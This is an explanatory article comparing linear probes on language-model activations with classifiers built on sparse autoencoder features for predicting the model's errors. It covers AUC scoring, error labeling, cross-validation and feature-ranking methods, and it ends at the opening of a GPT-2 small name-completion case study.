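# Linear Probes and Sparse Features as Predictors of a Language Model's Errors

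## Linear probes, sparse features and the score used to compare them

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To pick each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. These tend to differ between the questions a model gets right and the questions it gets wrong, and the difference is often large enough for a simple statistical classifier to identify many of the errors from the activations alone.

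Researchers build such classifiers in two main ways. One is to train a linear probe directly on the activations. The other is to pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites them as a short list of active "features", and then build the classifier on a few of those features. Many features come with plain-English descriptions.

An operator who knows which answers are likely to be wrong can send those questions to a stronger model, allow more reasoning time, or withhold the answers. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on activations from before the model produced any output, and used the predicted chance of success to route each question to one of several models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this routing matched the accuracy of the best single model while cutting the cost by up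 to 70%. They scored the probes by AUC (explained below), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, the probe reached 0.79, against 0.68 for a classifier given only the question's words and 0.67 for the question's length. But for the smaller, general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone (0.73) beat the probe (0.68).

More reasoning also weakened the signal. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, from low to high, the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network trained on the same activations still reached an AUC of 0.76, so part of the signal seems to remain in a form that a linear classifier doesn't detect. Probe performance also varies by subject. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language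 Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probes beat chance on trivia questions but did less well on mathematics.

### The residual stream and the error label

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, at every token position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input) plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

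Attention layers copy information from one token position to another, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. Researchers often look there for this reason. Here, "raw activations" means the numbers in the residual stream at one chosen layer and position, before any SAE has processed them.

Here, the classifier predicts an error label, which is 1 if the model's answer to a prompt was wrong and 0 if it was right. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, complete 300 sentences with a name, which gave 61 labels of 1 and 239 of 0. The label depends on the rule for what counts as the model's answer. A model can get a prompt wrong when it always takes its most probable next token, but get the same prompt right when it answers five times and the majority answer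 counts.

An error label describes one particular model's performance and is easy to confuse with a truth label, which describes a statement the model has read, whatever the model would have answered. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. The probes in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also predict truth labels, in this case whether each option of a multiple-choice question is the correct one. A truth classifier can succeed on a question that the model then gets wrong, and *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes that a wrong answer does not always mean the model was unable to tell true from false.

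### The linear probe

A linear probe is a logistic regression on the raw activations. If $x$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries, the probe computes

$$p(\text{error}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The probe multiplies the activation in each dimension by that dimension's weight and adds up the products, so $w \cdot x$ stands for $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$. It then adds the constant $b$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes about 0.12. Fitting the probe means adjusting $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible.

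The method comes from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of a trained network. They compared these probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without affecting the network. They also noted that fitting a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers.

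Alain and Bengio explain that fall by saying that layers turn information into a more usable form. A later layer cannot contain information about the image that the input lacked. Similarly, a page of hexadecimal code can hold all the information in a picture of a lion, but a person can readily recognize the lion only when the picture is displayed. A probe measures what a linear classifier can extract, so the information may still be present in another form when the probe scores poorly.

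Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far $x$ extends along it. The direction is "dense", meaning that in general all of its hundreds or thousands of entries are nonzero. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the whole residual stream were rotated, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. The individual dimensions are therefore an arbitrary choice of coordinates, so the probe's largest weights do not by themselves explain what it measures.

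### From neurons to a dictionary of features

One response is to keep the probe but limit its inputs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on at most $k$ neurons at a time. Neurons are units inside a transformer's layers. Each passes its value through a nonlinear function separately, so the rotation argument does not apply to them and a single neuron is more likely to be meaningful. The researchers tested more than 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties, such as whether a passage is Python code, seemed to have a dedicated neuron in the middle layers. Many neurons in the early layers were "polysemantic", meaning that they were active on many unrelated phrases.

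The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model can represent more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few properties are present at once. If this is right, the meaningful units are directions, and there are more of them than neurons or dimensions.

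An SAE is an attempt to find those directions. In the notation of Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma_{+}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ with one entry per feature. Its function $\sigma_{+}$ (not the sigmoid above) is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entry $z_i$ is the activation value of feature $i$ on that token, and it is zero for most features most of the time. Each feature has a direction, its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation value, then adds the results and a constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy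 of $x$.

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which penalizes activation and so trains the network to use few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A larger $\lambda$ makes the description of each token shorter and the copy worse. Sparsity also makes the method possible, since thousands of unknown values can be recovered from a few hundred numbers only if most of the unknown values are zero.

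Two groups brought the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

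After this training, another language model names the features. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues used, the model is given passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the feature will be on other passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

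Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. A description about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11. The highest score, 0.57, belonged to a feature for the number 5 that was also weakly active on personal names. That feature would not meet the definition in *Position* (2025), which requires an interpretable feature's values to track the presence or absence of a single concept. On average, the SAE features scored well above individual dimensions and random directions, though the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer. A label describes the text on which a feature is active, but it may not explain why the model made a mistake there.

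### What people hoped to gain from features

To train a probe, the researcher picks a task, collects answers labeled right or wrong, and finds the direction that best separates them, so a new task needs a new probe. An SAE's dictionary exists before anyone chooses a task. To predict errors with it, the researcher selects $k$ features (a feature set of size $k$) and fits a logistic regression on their activation values, with $k$ weights instead of the probe's $d$. The researcher uses the error labels only at this stage.

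Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* why restricting a classifier to a few sparse features might help. If a dictionary lists the concepts a model works with, a classifier limited to a few entries starts from a sensible assumption about what the answer could depend on. That should matter most when data are scarce or noisy. A probe trained on 300 labelled prompts from GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream has more weights than examples and can easily fit noise, while a probe on eight features has only eight weights.

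Sparse features are also attractive because they have names, so a reader can see a list of what a classifier depends on, which a dense direction doesn't provide. To detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, Kantamneni and colleagues selected eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. The classifier therefore depends partly on something sensible and partly on what looks like a coincidence.

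The strong version of the hope was that a few named features would predict errors as well as an opaque direction, or better, and would also explain the prediction. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the two predicted almost exactly as well as each other in GPT-2 small. Explanation is a separate matter from prediction. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that SAE features carried a signal about wrong answers in two of Google's Gemma 3 models, but changing the activations of selected features rarely corrected a wrong answer.

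### AUC: counting pairs

Comparing a probe with a feature set requires a metric that treats both alike, and most papers use AUC, often written as AUROC. AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success.

Suppose a model answers seven questions and gets three wrong, and a classifier assigns each answer a probability of being wrong. The wrong answers get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the right answers get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right answer gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher probability.

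| Score of the failure | Successes that it outranks | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 2 |

The failures win 9 pairs of 12, for an AUC of 0.75. A tied pair counts as half a win.

The name "area under the curve" comes from another way to compute the same number. Suppose every answer that scores above some threshold is flagged. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that get flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of successes that get flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a pair is ranked correctly, as *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) set out for medical diagnosis.

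Some predictors only answer yes or no. For these the pairs fall into three groups, and a short formula follows. The failure wins if the predictor flags it and leaves the success alone, which happens with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The pair is tied if the predictor flags both or neither, with probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR). In the remaining pairs the failure loses. Adding the wins to half the ties gives

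$$\text{AUC} = \text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big] = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}.$$

In the example, a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three failures and one of the four successes. The formula gives (1 + 2/3 − 1/4)/2, or about 0.71. Counting pairs gives the same result, since six wins and five ties make 8.5 out of 12. The yes/no version scores a little below the original 0.75 because it ignores the order within the flagged and unflagged groups.

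Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same result and shows how much the AUC can depend on the half point for ties. On one small dataset, the AUC was 0.604 with the half point and 0.364 without it, and two commands in the statistics package Stata returned these two different values. Ties matter for SAE features because a feature that is zero on most prompts produces many of them. Such a feature by itself behaves much like a yes/no predictor, whereas a probe gives nearly every prompt a different score. To compare a binary predictor with a continuous one, Muschelli suggests choosing the best threshold for the continuous predictor and comparing true and false positive rates there.

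### Unequal classes, and what AUC leaves out

Models usually get more answers right than wrong, so plain accuracy is a poor guide. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a probe on 412 partly written answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, 45 of which turned out to be incorrect. A predictor that calls every answer correct would be right 89% of the time and never find an error. Its AUC would be 0.5, because it gives the failure and the success in every pair the same score. The probe's AUC was 0.758. AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of failures to successes, because TPR is calculated only from the failures and FPR only from the successes.

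Many practitioners prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when one class is rare. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that the precision-recall area is not better in general for unequal classes, and that it can favour improvements in subgroups where positive labels are more common.

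AUC has its own limitations, including that it does not measure calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% chance of error are wrong. Halving every score in the seven-question example leaves the AUC at 0.75, even though the predictor then rates no answer as more likely wrong than right. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes it as a desirable property that AUC stays the same when the scores change but their order does not. This is useful for comparing rankings, but a system that uses the chance of an error to decide whether a second attempt is worthwhile needs accurate probabilities.

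AUC also averages over all thresholds, while anyone who uses a predictor has to pick one. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that the two rates behind the ROC curve are not relevant to the choice of a treatment. A doctor needs the chance that a patient is ill given a positive result, but the ROC curve gives the chance of a positive result given illness. The same problem arises in predicting a language model's errors. A flag that catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly marks 10% of right ones has an AUC of 0.85. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 errors and 50 correct answers, so a flagged answer is wrong 89% of the time. If only 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, the AUC is still 0.85, but the flag marks 40 errors and 95 correct answers, so a flagged answer is wrong only about 30% of the time.

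## How the comparison is run, step by step

The comparison uses one set of prompts, each with an error label and an activation vector. The linear probe and a classifier on $k$ SAE features are trained on the same labels and score the same held-out prompts. Any difference between them beyond their inputs, such as a different token position or more careful tuning of one of them, can produce a gap in AUC unrelated to sparse features.

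### Turning answers into error labels

Under greedy decoding, the model always takes its most probable next token, so each prompt has one answer and one label. Under sampling, the model draws each token at random according to its probability, and the same prompt can produce both right and wrong answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled $M$ answers per question (5 from GPT-OSS-20B and 50 from the smaller models) and estimated the success rate as

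$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{parse}(a_m) = a^*\big],$$

where "parse" extracts the final answer from response $a_m$, and $a^*$ is the correct answer. A yes/no label needs a further rule. Suppose that two of five sampled answers are right. The question counts as solved under "pass@5", which requires only one right answer. Under majority voting it counts as solved if the three wrong answers all differ, and as failed if all three agree.

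The labeling rule affects how well a probe can perform. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUC was 0.84 with greedy labels and 0.76 with labels from a majority vote of five. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy labels are less noisy. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC was lower with greedy labels (0.68) than with majority-vote labels (0.85). AUCs are therefore hard to compare unless the same rule produced their labels.

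Matching the answer to the reference is easiest when the options are fixed. For multiple-choice questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared the model's logits (raw token scores before conversion to probabilities) for the answer letters. In the simplest of their three set-ups, they took the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer, so they had no text to interpret. In the other two, the model also wrote out its reasoning, before or after the letter, and they had to extract the letter from the text. In all three, they recorded the margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. In the simplest set-up, the margin is negative exactly when the answer is wrong, and its size distinguishes a near miss from a confident error.

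Free-form answers need a parser, and a parser can mark an unfinished answer as wrong. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of answers to grade-school mathematics problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 new tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers that the parser could read were correct. Many of the answers originally counted as wrong had been cut off by the token limit, and a classifier trained on those labels would partly learn to predict long answers. Dropping unreadable answers avoids this problem but changes the set of questions under study, so the results should include the number dropped.

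### Choosing the layer and the position

Layers differ in how much of the signal they carry, so researchers usually try several and compare them on validation data. Lugoloobi and colleagues searched over layers, token positions and penalty strengths together. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their baseline classifiers did best on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, then used that layer for the SAE classifiers too, which if anything favours the baselines. The available SAEs may also limit the choice of layer, since each one works only at the layer it was trained on.

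The token position at which activations are read determines what the classifier predicts. Lugoloobi and colleagues read them at the last few tokens of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow the user's question and open the model's turn. The model hasn't written an answer yet, so the classifier can only predict whether it will fail on the question. That prediction is useful for deciding whether to send the question to a stronger model. Activations read after the answer also reflect what the model wrote, so the classifier can assess that particular answer. A system can use this assessment to withhold doubtful answers, but only after spending the compute to generate them.

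A test meant to forecast errors can accidentally check an answer the response has already stated. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* at first used the text of each response up to the line marked as the final answer. A later audit showed that 871 of 1,557 readable responses (56%) stated the correct conclusion before that line. On the mathematics problems, the text ended at the first appearance of the correct number if that came before the line, so the length of the text depended on the label. The revised test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from responses that have not stated an answer by then.

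Nourbakhsh and colleagues read six positions, including the text of the correct option and that of the strongest wrong option. Locating these two requires knowing the correct answer, so the team kept them separate from the positions that a deployed predictor could use.

When the reading covers several tokens, each feature's values need to be combined into one. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) used each feature's maximum over the answer's tokens to predict whether an answer written from retrieved documents contained claims that the documents did not support. Taking the maximum suits features that are rarely active. For example, a feature might be active on 0.3% of tokens in bad answers and 0.1% in good ones, independently from token to token. Over 100 tokens, it would be active at least once in about 26% of the bad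 answers and 10% of the good ones, which is a much easier difference to see.

The same operation makes little sense for raw activations, because their coordinates are arbitrary, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token is a fairer comparison. The simplest way to treat raw activations and sparse features equally is to use a single token position for both.

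### Splitting the data by question

The classifier will be used on new questions, so the test set must contain only questions it has not seen in any form. Nourbakhsh and colleagues presented each question in up to twelve versions, using three templates and up to four answer orders. They assigned about 60% of the original questions to discovery, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, and kept all versions of a question in the same set. If they had split the versions at random, nearly every test question would have had other versions in the training data, and a classifier could have scored well by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that splitting this way inflated results in earlier work on the same model. Sampled answers to the same question also have to stay in one set.

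Lugoloobi and colleagues also split the programming problems by date, based on each model's release, because older problems may have been in the model's training data.

A single split wastes data when there are only a few hundred prompts. Cross-validation divides the prompts into, say, five folds and uses each fold once for testing and the other four for training. Balancing the folds by label helps. With 61 errors in 300 prompts, as in the GPT-2 small experiment, each of five balanced folds holds about 12 errors.

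Tuning needs its own held-out data, taken from the training portion. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the validation method based on the number of examples. With more than 128 they set aside 20% for validation, with 13 to 128 they used six-fold cross-validation, and with 4 to 12 they left out two examples at a time.

### Fitting the probe

The first step is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training prompts alone. Otherwise the penalty described below would fall unevenly, since a dimension with small values needs a large weight to have the same effect. The probe then minimises

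$$\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to prompt $i$'s true label, and $c_i$ is a class weight. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights. By keeping the weights small, it limits overfitting when there are more dimensions than prompts.

A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{5}$ and kept the one with the best validation AUC. A badly chosen $C$ can make a probe perform much worse, so comparing a tuned feature set with an untuned probe is unfair.

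The alternative is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Kantamneni and colleagues used L2 for raw activations and L1 for SAE features, because an error signal in the residual stream will generally spread across all coordinates, while a good dictionary should concentrate it in a few entries. Very long inputs can also be compressed before fitting. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compressed 24,576 numbers per answer with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and tuned how many directions to keep along with the L2 penalty.

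Class weights stop the more common label from dominating the fit. A standard choice is to weight each example by $n/(2n_{\text{class}})$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $n_{\text{class}}$ is the number with the same label. With 61 errors and 239 successes, each error has weight 2.46 and each success 0.63, so the two classes have equal total weight. When errors are the minority, this weighting makes the predicted probabilities of error too high, and the AUC does not measure this calibration problem.

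### Ranking the features

For the sparse-feature side of the comparison, researchers pass the same activation vectors through the SAE encoder and then choose $k$ features. An exhaustive search is infeasible because a dictionary of 24,576 features contains about $3\times10^{30}$ different sets of eight. Researchers therefore usually score each feature, using only training data, and keep the $k$ with the highest scores.

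The simplest score is the difference in class means,

$$s_j = \big|\bar{z}_j^{(1)} - \bar{z}_j^{(0)}\big|,$$

where $\bar{z}_j^{(1)}$ is feature $j$'s mean activation on prompts that the model got wrong and $\bar{z}_j^{(0)}$ is its mean on the others. Kantamneni and colleagues used this rule. It favours features whose values happen to run large. Cohen's $d$ corrects for that by dividing by the pooled standard deviation:

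$$d_j = \frac{\bar{z}_j^{(1)} - \bar{z}_j^{(0)}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the feature's standard deviations in the two groups. The correction can matter a lot. In the data of Moghadasi and Ghaderi, one feature averaged 10.29 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and another averaged 0.757 on failures and 0.011 on successes. The first feature's difference in means is about 14 times larger, but the two $d$ values are almost equal, at 2.93 and 2.90.

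Mutual information measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. Xiong and colleagues estimated it by sorting the activation values into bins:

$$I(z_j; y) = \sum_{b}\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} p(b,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(b,y)}{p(b)\,p(y)}.$$

The sum runs over bins $b$ and labels $y$. If half the answers are wrong, a feature that identifies them perfectly scores 1 bit and an unrelated feature scores 0. Unlike the difference in means, this rule can find a feature that takes intermediate values on errors and either very low or very high values on successes. A logistic regression can't make much use of such a feature because it gives each input a single weight. Xiong and colleagues instead fitted a separate curve to each feature, which consistently did better than logistic regression.

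L1 regression scores all the features together. It fits one penalised classifier to the whole dictionary by minimising

$$\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|,$$

and ranks the features by $|w_j|$. The score of each feature then depends on what the others already contribute.

Attribution ranks features by their effect on the model's output. In the version that Nourbakhsh and colleagues used, the score of feature $j$ on prompt $i$ is

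$$a_{ij} = z_{ij}\; d_j\cdot(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $d_j$ here is the feature's decoder direction and each $u$ is the direction that the model's output layer uses to compute that answer's logit. A negative score means that the feature directly favours the wrong answer. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses the same quantity with the sign reversed and keeps the 100 features of greatest magnitude out of 131,072. The formula covers only the direct path to the output. To include the effect of later layers, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained a probe on the last layer, took the gradient of its output with respect to each feature and multiplied it by the feature's activation. The product estimates how much the probe's output would change if the feature were set to zero.

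Attribution and activation statistics can disagree sharply. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that ranked first on activation statistics barely changed this probability, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact, but it is consistent with their wider results. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, when removing a feature had an effect, gradients predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe.

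This is a good reason to use attribution when the aim is to change the model's behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use it to study misaligned outputs in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Earlier work selected features by how much their activations differed between two versions of a model. The argument for attribution is weaker when the aim is to predict errors. A feature that is active on difficult questions may predict errors very well, but attribution would rank it low if it doesn't push the model towards any particular answer.

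### How much the ranking rule matters

Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection rules on neurons rather than SAE features. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the properties and models in their study. "Optimal sparse probing" searches for the best set of $k$ neurons and, given enough time, can prove that the set it found is the best.

| Ranking rule | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=8$ | Running time (seconds) |
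|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 regression | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53 |
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |

The rules differ only slightly in performance, and the one that needs the least compute does well. L1 regression is slightly behind at $k=1$ and slightly ahead at $k=8$. Mueller and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the small model Pythia-70M, where L1 regression did better on small sets and the difference in means generally overtook it between $k=5$ and $k=10$. Neither result justifies a general preference, so it makes sense to choose the rule on validation data, along with the other settings.

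Scoring features one at a time can select features that carry the same information. If ten features are all active on the same word, and the model often fails on prompts with that word, all ten get high scores and can fill the top ten places. The start of the curve that Moghadasi and Ghaderi report is consistent with this redundancy. The AUC was 0.839 with one feature and 0.837 with ten, and rose to 0.872 only at twenty.

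L1 regression is less prone to the problem, because a second copy of a feature adds little to the fit but still increases the penalty. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares L1 selection with scoring neurons individually by AUC, for a classifier that detects machine-written text. On text from four language models, the L1 sets did as well or better with 58 to 74 neurons, compared with 238 to 784 for individual scoring. Part of that gap arises because individual scoring kept every neuron above a threshold and had no target size. However, L1 selection may keep whichever near-duplicate happens to fit the training sample slightly better, so a feature it leaves out may still be informative.

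Gurnee and colleagues also describe a compromise called adaptive thresholding. It fits a classifier on a large set of features, drops those with the smallest weights and repeats until $k$ remain.

Very rare features need separate treatment because a feature that is active on only three prompts, all of them failures, may match them by chance. Nourbakhsh and colleagues shortlisted only features that were active on at least 100 prompts in at least one setting and on fewer than 95% of prompts in every setting.

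Whichever rule selects the $k$ features, the last step is to fit a new logistic regression on them. The weights from an L1 ranking are not suitable for prediction, because the penalty shrank them and they were fitted alongside features that have since been dropped.

### The whole procedure in pseudocode

The version below uses an outer loop for testing and an inner loop for tuning, and ranks the features inside both. Ranking on the full dataset beforehand would let the test labels influence the choice of features, which inflates the test score.

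```
X = activations, one row per prompt (fixed layer and position)
y = error labels (1 = wrong)
q = question ID of each row
Z = SAE_encode(X)                        # uses no labels

for train, test in folds(grouped by q, balanced by y):

    # Linear probe
    for each C:
        for fit, val in inner_folds(train, grouped by q):
            standardise using fit; train L2 probe on X[fit]
            record AUC on X[val]
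    C_best = C with the highest mean validation AUC
    standardise using train; train L2 probe on X[train] with C_best
    raw_score[test] = probe output on X[test]

    # Feature sets
    for each k:
        for each C:
            for fit, val in inner_folds(train, grouped by q):
                S = top k features, ranked on Z[fit], y[fit]
                standardise using fit; train classifier on Z[fit, S]
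                record AUC on Z[val, S]
        C_best = C with the highest mean validation AUC
        S = top k features, ranked on Z[train], y[train]
        standardise using train; train on Z[train, S] with C_best
        sae_score[k][test] = classifier output on Z[test, S]

for each k:
    difference[k] = mean over folds of
                    AUC(sae_score[k]) - AUC(raw_score)
    interval[k]   = bootstrap over questions, same draws for both
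```

If the researcher is also choosing the layer, the position or the ranking rule, that choice should be made in the inner loop, along with $C$. The researcher computes the AUC separately for each fold because each fold has its own classifier, and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale. The selected features can also differ between folds. The researcher can get a single list to interpret by ranking the features again on all the data, but the reported AUC then measures the performance of the procedure, not of that particular list.

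### The paired difference and the curve against k

Both classifiers score the same test prompts, so the natural result to report is the difference between their AUCs. If a test set happens to contain failures that are easy to detect, both AUCs rise, and most of that increase cancels in the difference. Separate error bars on the two AUCs include this shared variation, so they often make the comparison look less certain than it is.

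A bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between the two AUCs. It draws questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, calculates both AUCs on them, and records the difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* draws whole questions rather than individual answers, because several answers to one question are not independent. The intervals can still be wide. In one of that paper's tests, with only about 19 wrong answers held out, adding activations to simpler predictors raised the AUC by 0.141, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.290.

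The main plot shows AUC against $k$, usually with $k$ on a logarithmic scale and the linear probe as a horizontal line. The informative parts of the curve are its height at $k=1$, the point where it levels off, and the gap to the linear probe that remains there. A second curve for randomly chosen features is also useful. When Xiong and colleagues reduced their set from 1,024 features to one, performance fell much more slowly with features ranked by mutual information than with random ones.

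Reporting only the best point on the test curve would favour the SAE, because it gets many attempts and the probe gets only one. If a single $k$ is needed, it should be chosen using validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues chose $k=16$ for readability and $k=128$ for performance. They acknowledge that they looked at test AUC when choosing $k$ and the SAEs, which they call a slight leakage, but say they relied on trends across many datasets.

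### What different values of k test

At $k=1$, the claim is that one feature, ideally one with a clear name, identifies the errors. This is hard to achieve even for simple properties. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and found that classifiers on most kinds of SAE needed about ten features before performance levelled off, while those on ReLU SAEs, a common kind, were still improving at 50. Errors have many causes, so one feature is even less likely to cover them. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true from false factual statements, small sets did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% at about 1,024 neurons. They interpreted this as the classifier detecting some sign of confusion at an unexpected statement, rather than a dedicated feature for falsehood.

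At around $k=20$, the claim is that a list of features short enough for a person to read carries most of the signal. SAEs have the most to offer in this range, and a slightly lower AUC than the probe's may be acceptable in exchange for a readable list. But a list of twenty near-duplicates or vague labels would not explain much, even though it is short.

Training the classifier on the full dictionary tests whether the SAE's encoding keeps the error signal in a form a linear classifier can use. A high AUC is not evidence that the signal is concentrated in a few concepts. For GPT-2 small, the classifier has 24,576 weights, 32 times as many as the probe, so its result also depends heavily on how well the penalty controls overfitting.

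## A worked case: GPT-2 small's failures on a name-completion task

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the comparison on a laptop, with one small model and 300 short prompts. Their linear probe reached an AUC of 0.929, and a classifier on the 100 highest-ranked SAE features reached 0.927. The counts they published show that a large part of both scores comes from a single word in the prompt.

### Indirect object identification

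The task is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task for *Interpretability in the Wild* partly because a simple algorithm solves it. The algorithm lists the names, drops any name that occurs twice and gives the one that remains.

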